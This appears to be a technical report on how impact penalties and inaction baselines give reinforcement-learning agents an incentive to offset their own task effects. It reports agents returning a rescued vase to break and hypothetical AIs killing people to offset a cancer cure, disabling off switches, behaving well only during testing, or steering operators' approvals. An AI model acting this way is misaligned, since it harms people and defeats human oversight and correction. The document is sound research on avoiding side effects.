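# Offsetting incentives in impact-penalized agents

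## Background: side effects, impact penalties and baselines

Designers subtract an impact penalty from an artificial agent's reward to stop the agent from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid. The penalty grows with the agent's effect on its environment. A recurring problem with such penalties is offsetting, in which the agent undoes or counterbalances its own effects to lower the penalty. Offsetting can be harmless tidying, but it can also reverse the outcome the agent was built to achieve.

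The agents in this report learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive a number after each one, and come to prefer the actions that lead to the highest total over time. The designer supplies the reward function, which is the rule that produces the numbers.

### Why designers penalize impact

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to list every such thing. Anything left out of the reward function effectively has zero value, so a tiny gain in speed is enough to justify wrecking it. Amodei and colleagues also expected unplanned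 changes to be bad on average, since the environment may already reflect what people want before the agent arrives.

A task effect is a change the agent causes that is part of the task's purpose, and a side effect is any other change it causes. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans accordingly split the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for the rest of the environment. Designers find the task part fairly easy to write because they built the agent for that task. The other part would have to cover everything else, so designers use a penalty on large changes as a coarse substitute.

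The substitute must allow some damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, compares breaking the vase with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Both are irreversible, but an agent can avoid the vase by taking a slightly longer route, while it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible acts would protect the vase but also prevent the agent from making the omelette, however much the designer wanted one. A penalty is more flexible because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

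### Reward minus penalty

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. One of the actions is the noop (doing nothing), which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

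Krakovna and colleagues write the total reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows the action, and the baseline s′ₜ₊₁ is the reference state the agent compares it with. The deviation measure d quantifies the difference between the two states, and the penalty weight β sets how much that difference counts against the task reward.

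To illustrate how the weight β works with invented figures, suppose that walking around the vase loses the agent 2 points in time, that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each incur a penalty of 5 points over the whole episode, and that making the omelette earns 50 points. The agent then walks around the vase, losing 2 points instead of 5, and makes the omelette for a net gain of 45. It would break the vase if β were less than two fifths of its current value, and would not make the omelette if β were more than ten times that value. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) suggest in *Conservative Agency* that a designer can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful.

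The penalty does not distinguish breaking the eggs, which the task requires, from breaking the vase. The agent breaks the eggs only because the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty. Any task effect that differs from the baseline can be penalized in this way, and these penalties create the incentive to offset.

The formula predates the 2018 paper and is still in use. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) wrote U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R the penalty and μ the weight, and asked for an upper bound on u so that no gain could outweigh an enormous impact. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times a rate of harm, measured against a reference action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarizes the literature as choosing a baseline, often inaction, and penalizing departures from it.

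### The starting-state and inaction baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting-state baseline, which is the state of the world when the agent began, so s′ₜ = s₀ at every step. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Krakovna and colleagues write this as sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the state at time t along a path on which the agent takes only noops from time 0.

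A conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, one of the small grid worlds in the same paper, shows the difference between the two baselines. A dish moves along the belt one square for each action the agent takes, and a hungry human eats it if it reaches the end. If the belt is off, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so the world after ten noops is the same as at the start and the two baselines coincide. If the belt is on, the starting-state baseline still has an uneaten dish in its original place, while in the inaction baseline the dish moves along and the human eats it. An agent that never touches the sushi therefore causes no deviation in the dish under the inaction baseline, but under the starting-state baseline it is penalized when the human eats the dish.

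Amodei and colleagues had already noted that an agent penalized for distance from the initial state would resist every source of change, including natural processes and other agents. Turner and colleagues give the example of a clock, whose hands move by themselves but still add to the agent's penalty.

Inaction baselines have their own difficulties, starting with how to define inaction. Armstrong and Levinstein use the worlds in which the AI was never successfully turned on, whereas Krakovna and colleagues use a running agent that only takes noops. These baselines can differ because a machine's presence may influence the people around it. Stopping is also not always passive, as in Amodei and colleagues' example of a robot carrying a heavy box.

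### Three deviation measures

A designer could compare two states feature by feature, but the answer would then depend on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan might count as constant under one description and as constantly changing under another. The three measures below look at what the agent could still bring about. Two of them rest on reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues define as

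R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from state x to state y, E is the expected value, the maximum runs over all the policies (rules for choosing actions) the agent could follow, and γᵣ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If y is three sure steps away and γᵣ is 0.99, reachability is 0.99³, about 0.97. If y is out of reach for good, it is 0.

**Unreachability** is one minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state:

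UR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ)

If an agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the baseline state in which the vase is intact, so the unreachability measure (UR) equals 1. UR is still 1 if the agent breaks a hundred vases.

The insensitivity affects how agents behave in the Box environment from the test suite *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent must push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where the box is stuck, or sideways by a slightly longer route. The agent cannot restore the exact starting state after either push, so both receive the maximum penalty. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with the unreachability penalty took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner, whichever baseline they used.

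**Relative reachability** is the average loss of reachability over all states s in the set of states S:

RR(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Two vases have four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Breaking the first vase makes two of these states unreachable, so with γᵣ = 1 the measure is 1/2. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the measure is 3/4.

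**Attainable utility**, which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces states with a set of n other reward functions the agent might have had. Krakovna and colleagues put it in the form

AU(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′ₜ) − Vᵢ(sₜ)|

where Vᵢ(s) is the most discounted reward an agent could collect from state s if it pursued the i-th function.

Suppose one function rewards having flowers in the vase and another rewards standing at the door, each with a maximum value of 1. Breaking the vase lowers the first value from 1 to 0 and does not change the second, so AU = 1/2.

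The reward functions need not be related to what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their grid worlds. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. Spilled paint, for example, hinders many goals that involve a clean floor, whichever of them is the right one. With one reward function for each state, and some conditions on returning to that state, attainable utility approximates relative reachability. In the Box environment, both measures led agents to take the longer, safer route.

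### Discounting, and whether gains count

Two further settings look like technical details, but they decide whether an agent has anything to offset.

The first is the reachability discount γᵣ. At γᵣ = 1, reachability is undiscounted, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching a state. Below 1, R also depends on how long it takes to get there. For example, an agent might have opened a drawer that it could shut in one action. With γᵣ = 0.99, the unreachability of the closed drawer is 0.01, and at β = 100 the agent loses a point for every step it leaves the drawer open. Without discounting, it loses nothing by leaving the drawer open. A designer who wants an agent to avoid needless reversible changes therefore needs some discounting or a similar device, which also gives the agent a standing reason to reverse any such changes.

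The second setting is the treatment of gains. Relative reachability, as defined above, uses the truncation max(x, 0), which counts losses and ignores gains. Attainable utility uses the absolute difference |x|, so it penalizes a gain as much as a loss of the same size. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as a free choice and test each measure with both treatments.

Suppose rain is about to come in through a window and ruin some papers, and the agent shuts the window. Under the inaction baseline, the papers are ruined. If we count only two states, dry papers and ruined papers, and don't discount reachability, the agent can reach both states when the papers are dry (it could soak them itself) but only the ruined state once they are ruined. With truncation, the penalty is 0 because the agent has lost no option that the baseline offers. With the absolute difference, the agent receives a penalty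 of β/2 for saving the papers.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve possible goals. They concede that this looks confusing at first, but they do it to handle shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leads to a state in which it can achieve none of those goals. Avoiding shutdown keeps its options open, which is only a gain relative to the baseline, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline. Under relative reachability and attainable utility, agents disabled an off switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted all changes. They add that counting all changes can also deter an agent from making improvements people would welcome.

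### Interference and offsetting

Interference means stopping changes the agent did not cause, such as the human eating the meal at the end of the belt. Offsetting means undoing or counterbalancing changes the agent did cause, because this lowers the penalty.

In the 2018 experiments, interference occurred in the sushi restaurant. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal square and could get there just as quickly whether or not it took the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led it to take the dish, for a score of 0 out of a best possible 1. With the inaction baseline, the agent scored near 1 under every penalty. The unreachability penalty caused no interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty stayed at its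 maximum throughout and did not affect the agent's choices.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later made the idea exact. Set the task reward to zero, so that only the part of the reward meant to prevent side effects remains. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy π then earns more from the start than the default policy π′, for instance doing nothing:

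W(π) > W(π′)

where W is the expected discounted total of that remaining reward. An agent with no task should have no reason to act, and if it has one, the penalty supplied it.

In a deterministic world the inaction baseline passes this test, because an agent that does nothing matches the baseline exactly and incurs no penalty, and no policy can do better. But the test cannot detect offsetting, because an agent without a task has made no changes to undo. An agent with a task has to depart from the baseline, and may then be penalized at every later step for having done so. The agent with the drawer can end the penalty by closing the drawer, which is clean-up that most designers would welcome. But an agent that has just saved a vase from a conveyor belt can end the penalty by putting the vase back, which is harmful offsetting. A baseline that covers only the agent's last action removes the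 incentive in both cases. When does an impact penalty give an agent an incentive to undo its own work, and when do its designers want that work undone?

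## Before 2018: the cancer cure that leaves the death rate unchanged

The worry that an impact penalty could reward an agent for offsetting the effects of its own success is older than the grid-world experiments. One of the first statements of this worry is in Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article about a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out limited tasks while avoiding large side effects. If asked to cure cancer with minimum impact, such a system may cure cancer and then kill enough people to keep the world's annual death statistics unchanged.

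The edit history of *Low impact* on the forum LessWrong names the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as the article's creator but leaves the date blank. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, Arbital, a website meant to succeed Wikipedia, ended in 2017, and the LessWrong team later moved its public articles to the forum. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates much of Arbital's writing on AI alignment to around 2015 to 2017. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, a companion page last edited in December of that year, already lists low-impact AI as a use for such a measure. The cancer example therefore probably dates from 2015 to 2017.

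### How killing people lowers the penalty

Yudkowsky first considers counting the variables an AI affects. This fails because every event slightly influences everything that comes later. All actions would then receive the same maximum penalty, so the penalty wouldn't affect which one the AI chose.

He therefore turns to distance. The Arbital article fixes a null policy π₀, under which the AI does nothing (an inaction baseline), and makes the penalty for any other policy πₖ proportional to

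E[‖(o | π₀) − (o | πₖ)‖]

Here (o | π) is the outcome if the AI follows policy π, and the double bars stand for the distance between two outcomes. Yudkowsky assumes for the sake of argument that a sensible distance exists, whether the AI models the world as atoms, quarks or something coarser.

The AI has to cure cancer, and among the policies that do so it picks the one with the smallest penalty. The cure moves the world away from the null outcome because fewer people die, but the AI can reduce this distance by changing something else. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 million people die each year under the null policy and that the cure prevents 10 million of these deaths. The total falls to 50 million, a distance of 10 million. If the AI also kills 10 million other people, cancer is still cured, but the total returns to 60 million and the distance in deaths is zero.

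The example depends on the AI treating the death rate as a quantity, as Yudkowsky specifies. If it compared the fate of each person instead, the killings would increase the distance. Ten million people would be alive who would otherwise have died, and another ten million would be dead who would otherwise have lived. Suppose the distance includes both counts, with weight a on the total number of deaths and weight b on individual fates. Killing n million people, for n up to 10, gives a penalty of

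a(10 − n) + b(10 + n) = 10(a + b) + (b − a)n

The killings lower the penalty whenever a is greater than b. A designer could make b larger. But the cure also changes other totals, such as the world's population and resource use, and killing people would bring several of these back towards their old values at once.

Adjusting the penalty weight β does not help much either, because raising it strengthens the AI's incentive to kill and lowering it weakens the protection against every other side effect. Rewarding the AI for keeping the task done, as some later proposals do, would also not be enough if "done" only means that nobody has cancer.

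Yudkowsky also imagines an AGI that edits its programmers to behave as they would have if it had done nothing. He expects an AI to have more such options as it becomes more capable. A more capable system might alter people's brains so that they do not notice its changes. If it had made a hostile AI less likely, it might set up random generators of hostile AIs to restore the earlier risk. An AI could therefore behave well throughout testing and start offsetting only once it is capable enough to find a way.

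### Which consequences should be exempt?

People who ask for a cancer cure want the death rate to fall, though they may not think to say so. In another example from the Arbital article, people ask an AGI to paint all cars pink. They expect the owners to see the new colour and do not want the AGI to obscure anyone's vision to prevent it. Both requests have unstated consequences that the AI should not prevent.

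These consequences can be much larger than the task. Yudkowsky imagines people using a low-impact AGI for a single act that reduces the chance of another AI destroying the world. If the penalty covers that benefit, the benefit may be so large that every other effect is negligible by comparison. The AGI might also choose a method less likely to work, or raise the risk again afterwards.

Exempting everything that follows from the completed task from the impact penalty removes the incentive for harmful offsetting, but it also removes the protection against harm from anything the AI builds into its method. The AI is then not penalized for the fall in deaths after it cures cancer, so it has no reason to kill anyone to offset it. Now suppose an AI told to paint cars pink uses self-replicating pink nanomachines, which keep copying themselves after the cars are painted and eat some bystanders. These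 effects also follow from the completed task, so the AI isn't penalized for them.

People can easily tell these cases apart, because they are happy for car owners to notice the paint but not for it to eat them. But this makes the boundary value-laden, a term that *By Editor*, an index of the site Arbital, applies to anything an agent cannot evaluate without complex human goals. That is a serious problem for an impact penalty, which was attractive because "low impact" might be a simpler idea than "low badness". Designers lose that advantage if they have to specify which consequences are bad.

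Yudkowsky then looks for a test that does not depend on values. Most ways of painting a car pink lead people to see that it is pink, and only a few lead to runaway replication. The AI could penalize only the unusual consequences of a task. This gives the right answer for the cars, and also for cancer, since almost any cure would reduce deaths.

One difficulty is what "most" means. If every possible design of replicating paint counts as a separate way of doing the task, replicating paints might outnumber ordinary ones. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone could define the measure rigorously, and whether a rigorous version would have its own problems.

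His counterexample is a nuclear power plant. If people tell an AGI to shut one down, they want it to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, not to release a typical amount. If most ways of shutting down the plant leak a little, the test allows the leak, and an AI that aims for typical consequences has no reason to do better. The test works only when the usual consequences are welcome, and judging whether they are requires human values.

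This is a strong argument against two particular rules, but it does not prove that every value-free rule must fail. Yudkowsky calls the classification difficult but says it might still be possible.

### Whitelists and questions to the operators

If the boundary does need human values, a designer might be able to supply them in small amounts. The Arbital article suggests a whitelist of allowed effects for each task. For the cancer cure, the designer could allow people to notice that they feel healthier, and allow more people to be alive and using more resources. The AI would then minimize all other effects.

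A whitelist stops the AI from offsetting the listed benefits, but it has to be fairly complete. Yudkowsky mentions that hospital incomes would drop after a cancer cure. If the designer forgot to list this, the AI could lower its penalty by giving hospitals other patients to treat, perhaps by making people ill. The entries also have to be precise. Exempting any change in the death rate would remove the AI's incentive to kill people to offset the lives saved, but it would also let the AI raise the death rate without penalty.

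The other fallback is to have the AI report a plan's large effects to its operators, sorted by size, and let them decide. The impact measure then only has to find large changes, and the operators judge which are good. To catch the killings, the measure has to list them separately from the lives saved, because the net change in deaths is zero. Requiring the operators' approval also creates a new risk, because an AI that plans over several tasks may gain by influencing what they approve.

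A commenter on *Low impact* questioned whether designers should try to keep human judgment out at all, and proposed an AI that avoids any change it predicts a person would call problematic. Even if the AI could not learn which changes are important, it could learn which are big. If 1% of big changes are important, it could give every big change a 1% chance of being important, and so do at least as well as an AI with a separate impact measure. Offsetting would need no special treatment as long as the AI predicted that people would object to the killings and welcome the fall in deaths.

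Yudkowsky's reply was partly that human attention is limited. He imagined ten checkers who can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 in total. If the AI ranked a catastrophic act 1,000th on its list of possible problems, nobody would look at it. He also doubted that predictions learned from labelled examples would be accurate for unfamiliar plans, and thought that designers could be less nervous about a safety rule if they understood what it measured. The two sides mainly disagree about how far learned judgments generalize, and neither offered an experiment.

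### Billions of features

Armstrong and Levinstein worked on the same problem at about the same time. Their paper appeared in 2017 but has 2015 on its title page, and Yudkowsky's article mentions earlier suggestions by Armstrong, which it describes as mostly shot down. Armstrong and Levinstein write that designers want a low negative impact, but a low impact overall would also rule out the good effects.

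Their baseline is a world in which the AI never turns on. That world has to be a real possibility, so they send the switch-on signal along a wire through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI then compares the futures it expects given X with those it expects given ¬X.

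No two such futures are identical down to the last particle, so Armstrong and Levinstein compare them on a long list of features. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think a superintelligent AI would require millions or even billions of these features. The features need not matter to anyone. They hope that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

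If V_w is the full list of values in world w, one version of the penalty is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

This is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any complete list.

An example with two features shows how this affects offsetting. Suppose that without the AI there would certainly be 60 million deaths and high hospital incomes, and that after the cure there are certainly 50 million deaths and low incomes. The two lists don't match, so R is 1, its maximum. If the AI kills 10 million people but incomes stay low, the lists still don't match and R is still 1. The AI has to restore both features to bring R down to 0. With billions of features, restoring them all would be extremely hard, so the AI would usually gain nothing by killing people.

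Once the cure has pushed R to 1, the penalty also stops restraining the AI, which can do any amount of further damage without increasing R. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the formula could work too. A version that scored each feature separately would restore some restraint, but it would also reward the AI for each feature it put back. They acknowledge in a footnote that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the features to any values it chose, and they aim to catch the AI before it gets that far.

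### Letting the wanted effect through

Armstrong and Levinstein thought it unsafe to gradually lower the penalty weight until the AI acts, an approach Turner and colleagues later suggested. A designer might make a million small reductions with no result, and the next one might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There might be no safe setting, because even the news that the AI had done something could affect economic policy or the future of AI research, and the AI might be able to predict this. Armstrong and Levinstein preferred to explicitly exempt the wanted effect from the penalty, and proposed several ways to do it.

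**An exempt output channel.** The AI sends a message O, and the designer excludes the contents of O from the penalty. If the AI is off, another system sends a random message, so that any message has some chance of appearing without the AI. The penalty then compares worlds with the same message:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

Suppose the message is a recipe for a cancer drug. The baseline is a world where the random system happened to produce the same recipe. People make the drug in that world too, and the death rate falls. Killing people to restore the old death rate would move the world away from the baseline, so the penalty now discourages it.

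The channel therefore stops harmful offsetting for any benefit that comes from the message, but in the same way as the patch that exempts everything after the completed task. If the message were a recipe for replicating pink paint, the baseline would contain the replicating paint too. Armstrong and Levinstein state that the message can still be very dangerous. The design also penalizes large effects that the AI causes by any other route.

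In a narrower version, the designer exempts a result instead of a message. Suppose people want stock market advice and promise to announce in a year that it was good if their fortune has grown tenfold. The penalty compares only worlds in which they make this announcement. In the baseline, they became rich through a lucky random tip, so the AI gains nothing by making them poor again. A catastrophe would still increase the penalty, because catastrophes do not usually accompany lucky stock tips.

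This method handles both parts of the problem better than the open channel does, but only for results that could plausibly have happened anyway. Armstrong and Levinstein want the chance of success without the AI to be not too low. Their example is picking the best of a thousand stocks, where a random choice succeeds one time in a thousand. A random message is far less likely to contain a cure for cancer. The method also resembles Yudkowsky's test of what most ways of doing a task would cause, and has trouble with the same nuclear plant example. If successful shutdowns without the AI usually leak some radioactivity, the AI minimizes its penalty by leaking a similar amount.

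In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people need to aim a laser to deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help because saving the planet is a very large impact. The example therefore uses two AIs. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate, and each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser will miss for lack of the other coordinate, so each AI can give its correct coordinate with little impact. In reality both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

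Neither AI has any reason to undo the rescue. In the worlds that count towards Alice's penalty, the laser misses, so there is nothing to offset. She is indifferent, or nearly so, to what happens in worlds where Bob is on. This design gives the most complete protection of the three, and unlike the stock market design, it does not require the result to be likely without the AI.

The design works only if people can divide the task into parts that are useless separately and Alice does not expect a correct y-coordinate from anywhere else. Similar reasoning can also hide a large, unwanted impact. Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with noticing that if two AGIs share a task, and each would take over if the other stopped, each can conclude that its own impact is almost zero.

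A more basic limit is that Alice and Bob must not find out about each other. If they were robots that could move around, each might see that the other was on while still having to act as if it were off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined then. They considered having each AI derive a general concept of low impact and pass it to a second agent that would work in the open, but they had no reliable way to rule out perverse concepts, such as one that permits a nuclear war whenever the other AI is on. So the laser design works for an AI that outputs a number and sees nothing more, but it does not yet extend to a robot that stays beside its work and can reverse it.

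## 2018 to 2019: the vase on the conveyor belt

Armstrong and Levinstein's laser design protects the task effect only when the AIs cannot see or touch the result. In June 2018, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind tested the opposite situation in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, where an agent stays beside its finished work and has time to reverse it. They rewarded the agent for taking a vase off a moving conveyor belt. Under some impact penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

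This was the first version of their paper on relative reachability. They revised it in 2019 under the title *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, with more penalties and more runs. They first attributed the behaviour to the deviation measure, and later to the baseline.

### The Vase environment

The Vase environment uses the same belt as the sushi restaurant, but the belt carries a vase, which falls off and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a one-off reward of 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. There is no other reward and no penalty for moving, and every episode lasts 20 steps.

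A score hidden from the agent measures how well it does what the designers want. In the 2018 paper, this score is 50 if the vase stays intact and 0 if it breaks. In the code DeepMind added to *AI Safety Gridworlds* later that month, the score rises by 50 when the agent takes the vase off the belt and falls by 50 when the vase breaks. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone therefore scores 50, one that puts it back on the belt scores 0, and one that never touches it scores −50. The first two agents receive the same visible reward.

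MASA's *Conveyor Belt*, the documentation of a later copy of the environment, gives the layout. The room is 7 by 7 squares, including the walls. The belt runs left to right along the middle row, with four moving squares and a fifth where the vase breaks. The vase starts on the first square. The agent starts two rows above the belt and one column to the right of the vase. If the agent walks into the vase, it pushes the vase one square in the same direction, unless something is in the way. After each of the agent's moves, the belt carries the vase one square to the right.

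On this layout, the fastest rescue takes two moves. The agent steps down, and the belt brings the vase directly beneath it. The agent steps down again, pushes the vase off the far side of the belt and collects 50 points. If the agent stopped here, the vase would be safe for the rest of the episode.

To put the vase back, the agent has to push it from below. It walks around the vase in steps 3 to 6 by moving right, down, down and left. On step 7 it moves up and pushes the vase onto the belt. The belt carries the vase to the end, where it breaks on step 9. If the agent had done nothing from the start, the vase would have broken on step 4, so from step 9 onwards the vase is in the same condition as in the inaction baseline.

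An agent without an impact penalty has no reason to make these extra moves. In *AI Safety*, a post about the paper, Krakovna (2018) explains that the team designed the belt to expose bad incentives a penalty could introduce, so an agent with no penalty behaves correctly there.

### Why no penalty weight makes the agent keep the vase safe

A simplified calculation shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose the agent does not discount later rewards, and the deviation is 0.1 for each step the vase is off the belt and zero once it is back. If the agent rescues the vase on step 2 and never puts it back, the vase is off the belt for 19 of the 20 steps.

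With β = 10, the agent loses 1 point for each of those steps. Leaving the vase off the belt earns 50 − 19 = 31 points. Putting it back after 2 steps earns 50 − 2 = 48, and doing nothing all episode earns 0. The agent therefore does best by putting the vase back. The same calculation for a much lower and a much higher weight gives:

| What the agent does | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
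| Rescues the vase and leaves it off the belt | 48.1 | 31 | −520 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back after 2 steps | 49.8 | 48 | −10 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving the vase off the belt earns 50 − 1.9β, and putting it back earns 50 − 0.2β. Putting it back is better by 1.7β, so no positive β makes keeping the vase safe the best choice. The agent rescues the vase and then returns it to the belt when β is below 250, and does not rescue it when β is above 250.

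In the earlier example of the vase and the omelette, a designer could find a weight that protected the vase and still allowed the omelette, because the agent could earn the omelette's reward only by breaking the eggs. Here the agent has already collected the 50 points when it decides whether to put the vase back, so the points are the same either way and don't affect its choice. Raising the reward to 5,000 would make the rescue worthwhile at higher weights, but the agent would still return the vase. A state-based reward would affect the choice, because the agent would lose it by returning the vase.

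The calculation counts only 2 steps of deviation from the baseline, but on MASA's layout the deviation lasts 7. The agent needs five moves to return the vase, which then takes two more steps to break, and until it breaks it still differs from the broken vase in the baseline. With all 7 steps counted, returning the vase with β = 10 earns 43, which is still more than 31.

The deviation of 0.1 is also approximate, but it is realistic for discounted unreachability. If the agent stands still after the rescue, it is eight moves from the exact baseline state once the vase in the baseline has broken: five to return the vase and three to walk back to its starting square. With a reachability discount of 0.99, the unreachability is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 0.08.

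Free movement matters more. If the agent lost 1 point for each move and none for standing still, returning the vase would lose it 5 extra points and save it 1.2β in penalties, so it would leave the vase off the belt whenever β was below about 4.2. A designer could set β that low, but this would also weaken the protection against every other side effect. The episode must also last long enough after the rescue. If it ended within a few steps, the agent could not reduce the deviation soon enough to gain anything.

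### The first explanation: a symmetric distance

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues compared five penalties and averaged the results over 5 runs. One penalty measured the distance between the current state and the baseline by adding up the differences in the horizontal and vertical positions of the agent and the vase. With the inaction baseline and a penalty weight below a certain threshold, the agent rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt, for a hidden score of 0. Above that threshold, it never touched the vase. A version that measured only the vase's position gave similar results.

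We can reproduce this pattern by hand from MASA's layout, using only the vase's position. If the agent rescues the vase on step 2 and leaves it there, the distances over the 20 steps add up to 73. If it returns the vase by the quickest route, they add up to 20. The agent earns 50 − 73β for leaving the vase off the belt and 50 − 20β for returning it. As long as β is below 2.5, it earns more by returning the vase than by doing nothing.

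An agent could lower both totals by rescuing the vase nearer the end of the belt, but returning it would still incur the smaller penalty. From step 4 to step 20, an intact vase must be at least one square from where the baseline vase lies broken, so keeping it intact incurs a penalty of at least 17β over those 17 steps. An agent that takes the vase off at the last possible moment and returns it immediately loses only 10β.

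Krakovna and colleagues blamed the symmetry of the distance. The distance from an intact vase to a broken one is the same as the distance from a broken vase to an intact one:

d(intact; broken) = d(broken; intact)

The agent therefore receives the same penalty for saving a vase that would have broken as for breaking one that would have survived. Undiscounted relative reachability penalizes only the breaking. If we count just two states, intact and broken, breaking a safe vase gives a deviation of 1/2 and saving a doomed one gives 0, as with the papers saved from the rain.

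The experiment supported this explanation. With undiscounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline, the agent rescued the vase and then left it alone. In her post, Krakovna called the agent's behaviour under the distance penalty "overcompensation", or "offsetting", and wrote that a reachability measure removed the incentive for it.

According to the paper, however, discounted relative reachability could still produce the behaviour if the discount factor was low and the episodes were long, because a small penalty would add up over time. The 2018 experiments did not test this on the belt.

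### The 2019 results

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in the revised paper by training agents with tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state and adjusts the entries towards the total reward it can expect. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and tuned the weight β over values from 0.1 to 300, so a badly chosen β is unlikely to explain the failures.

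They combined three baselines with the three deviation measures, both without discounting and with a discount factor of 0.99. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they also compared counting only losses (truncation) with counting both losses and gains (the absolute difference). This distinction doesn't apply to unreachability, because it can never be negative. In the table, "keeps" means the agent rescues the vase and leaves it off the belt, and "returns" means it puts the vase back.

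| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | keeps | returns | keeps |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | keeps | returns | keeps |
| Relative reachability, discounted, gains and losses | keeps | returns | keeps |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | keeps | keeps | keeps |
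| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | keeps | returns | keeps |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | keeps | returns | keeps |
| Attainable utility, discounted, gains and losses | keeps | returns | keeps |
| Attainable utility, undiscounted, losses only | keeps | unclear | keeps |
| Attainable utility, undiscounted, gains and losses | keeps | returns | keeps |

All the failures are in the inaction baseline column, and some occur with asymmetric measures that count only losses. So offsetting does not require a symmetric distance. The inaction baseline creates the incentive, and the deviation measure determines whether the agent's penalty reflects it.

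In *Measuring side effects*, a set of slides from early 2019, Krakovna (2019) lists "no offsetting incentive" as a separate property that a good measure should have, which the 2018 paper had not done. She attributes the incentive to the inaction baseline. Her definition covers only undoing the effects of achieving the objective, which is harmful offsetting, and so excludes clean-up.

### How the deviation measure permits or prevents offsetting

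The two-state version of the problem explains most of the middle column. Just after the rescue, if the vase in the baseline has already broken, the agent can reach the broken state from the baseline at once but can never reach the intact state. In the agent's actual situation, the vase is still intact, and the agent needs seven steps to reach the broken state.

Without discounting, both states count as fully reachable from the agent's actual state, so a penalty on lost reachability alone is zero. The agent is not penalized for rescuing the vase because the rescue is reversible, and putting the vase back would not reduce the penalty. Undiscounted unreachability is also zero, since the agent can still reach the baseline state.

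With a discount of 0.99, the reachability of the broken state falls from 1 to 0.99⁷, or about 0.93, so the average loss over the two states is about 0.034. With β = 10, the penalty is roughly a third of a point for every step the agent stays in this situation. This is enough to cause offsetting because the agent loses no reward by moving and has nothing else to do. The 2018 warning mentioned a low discount factor and long episodes, but offsetting occurred with a factor of 0.99 and an episode of 20 steps.

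Counting gains makes the penalty much larger. An agent that rescues the vase can still reach the intact state, which can't be reached again in the baseline. This gain is the benefit the designer wanted from the rescue, but it adds 1/2 to the deviation whether or not the designer discounts reachability. The agent can remove it only by letting the vase break, so every measure that used absolute differences failed with the inaction baseline.

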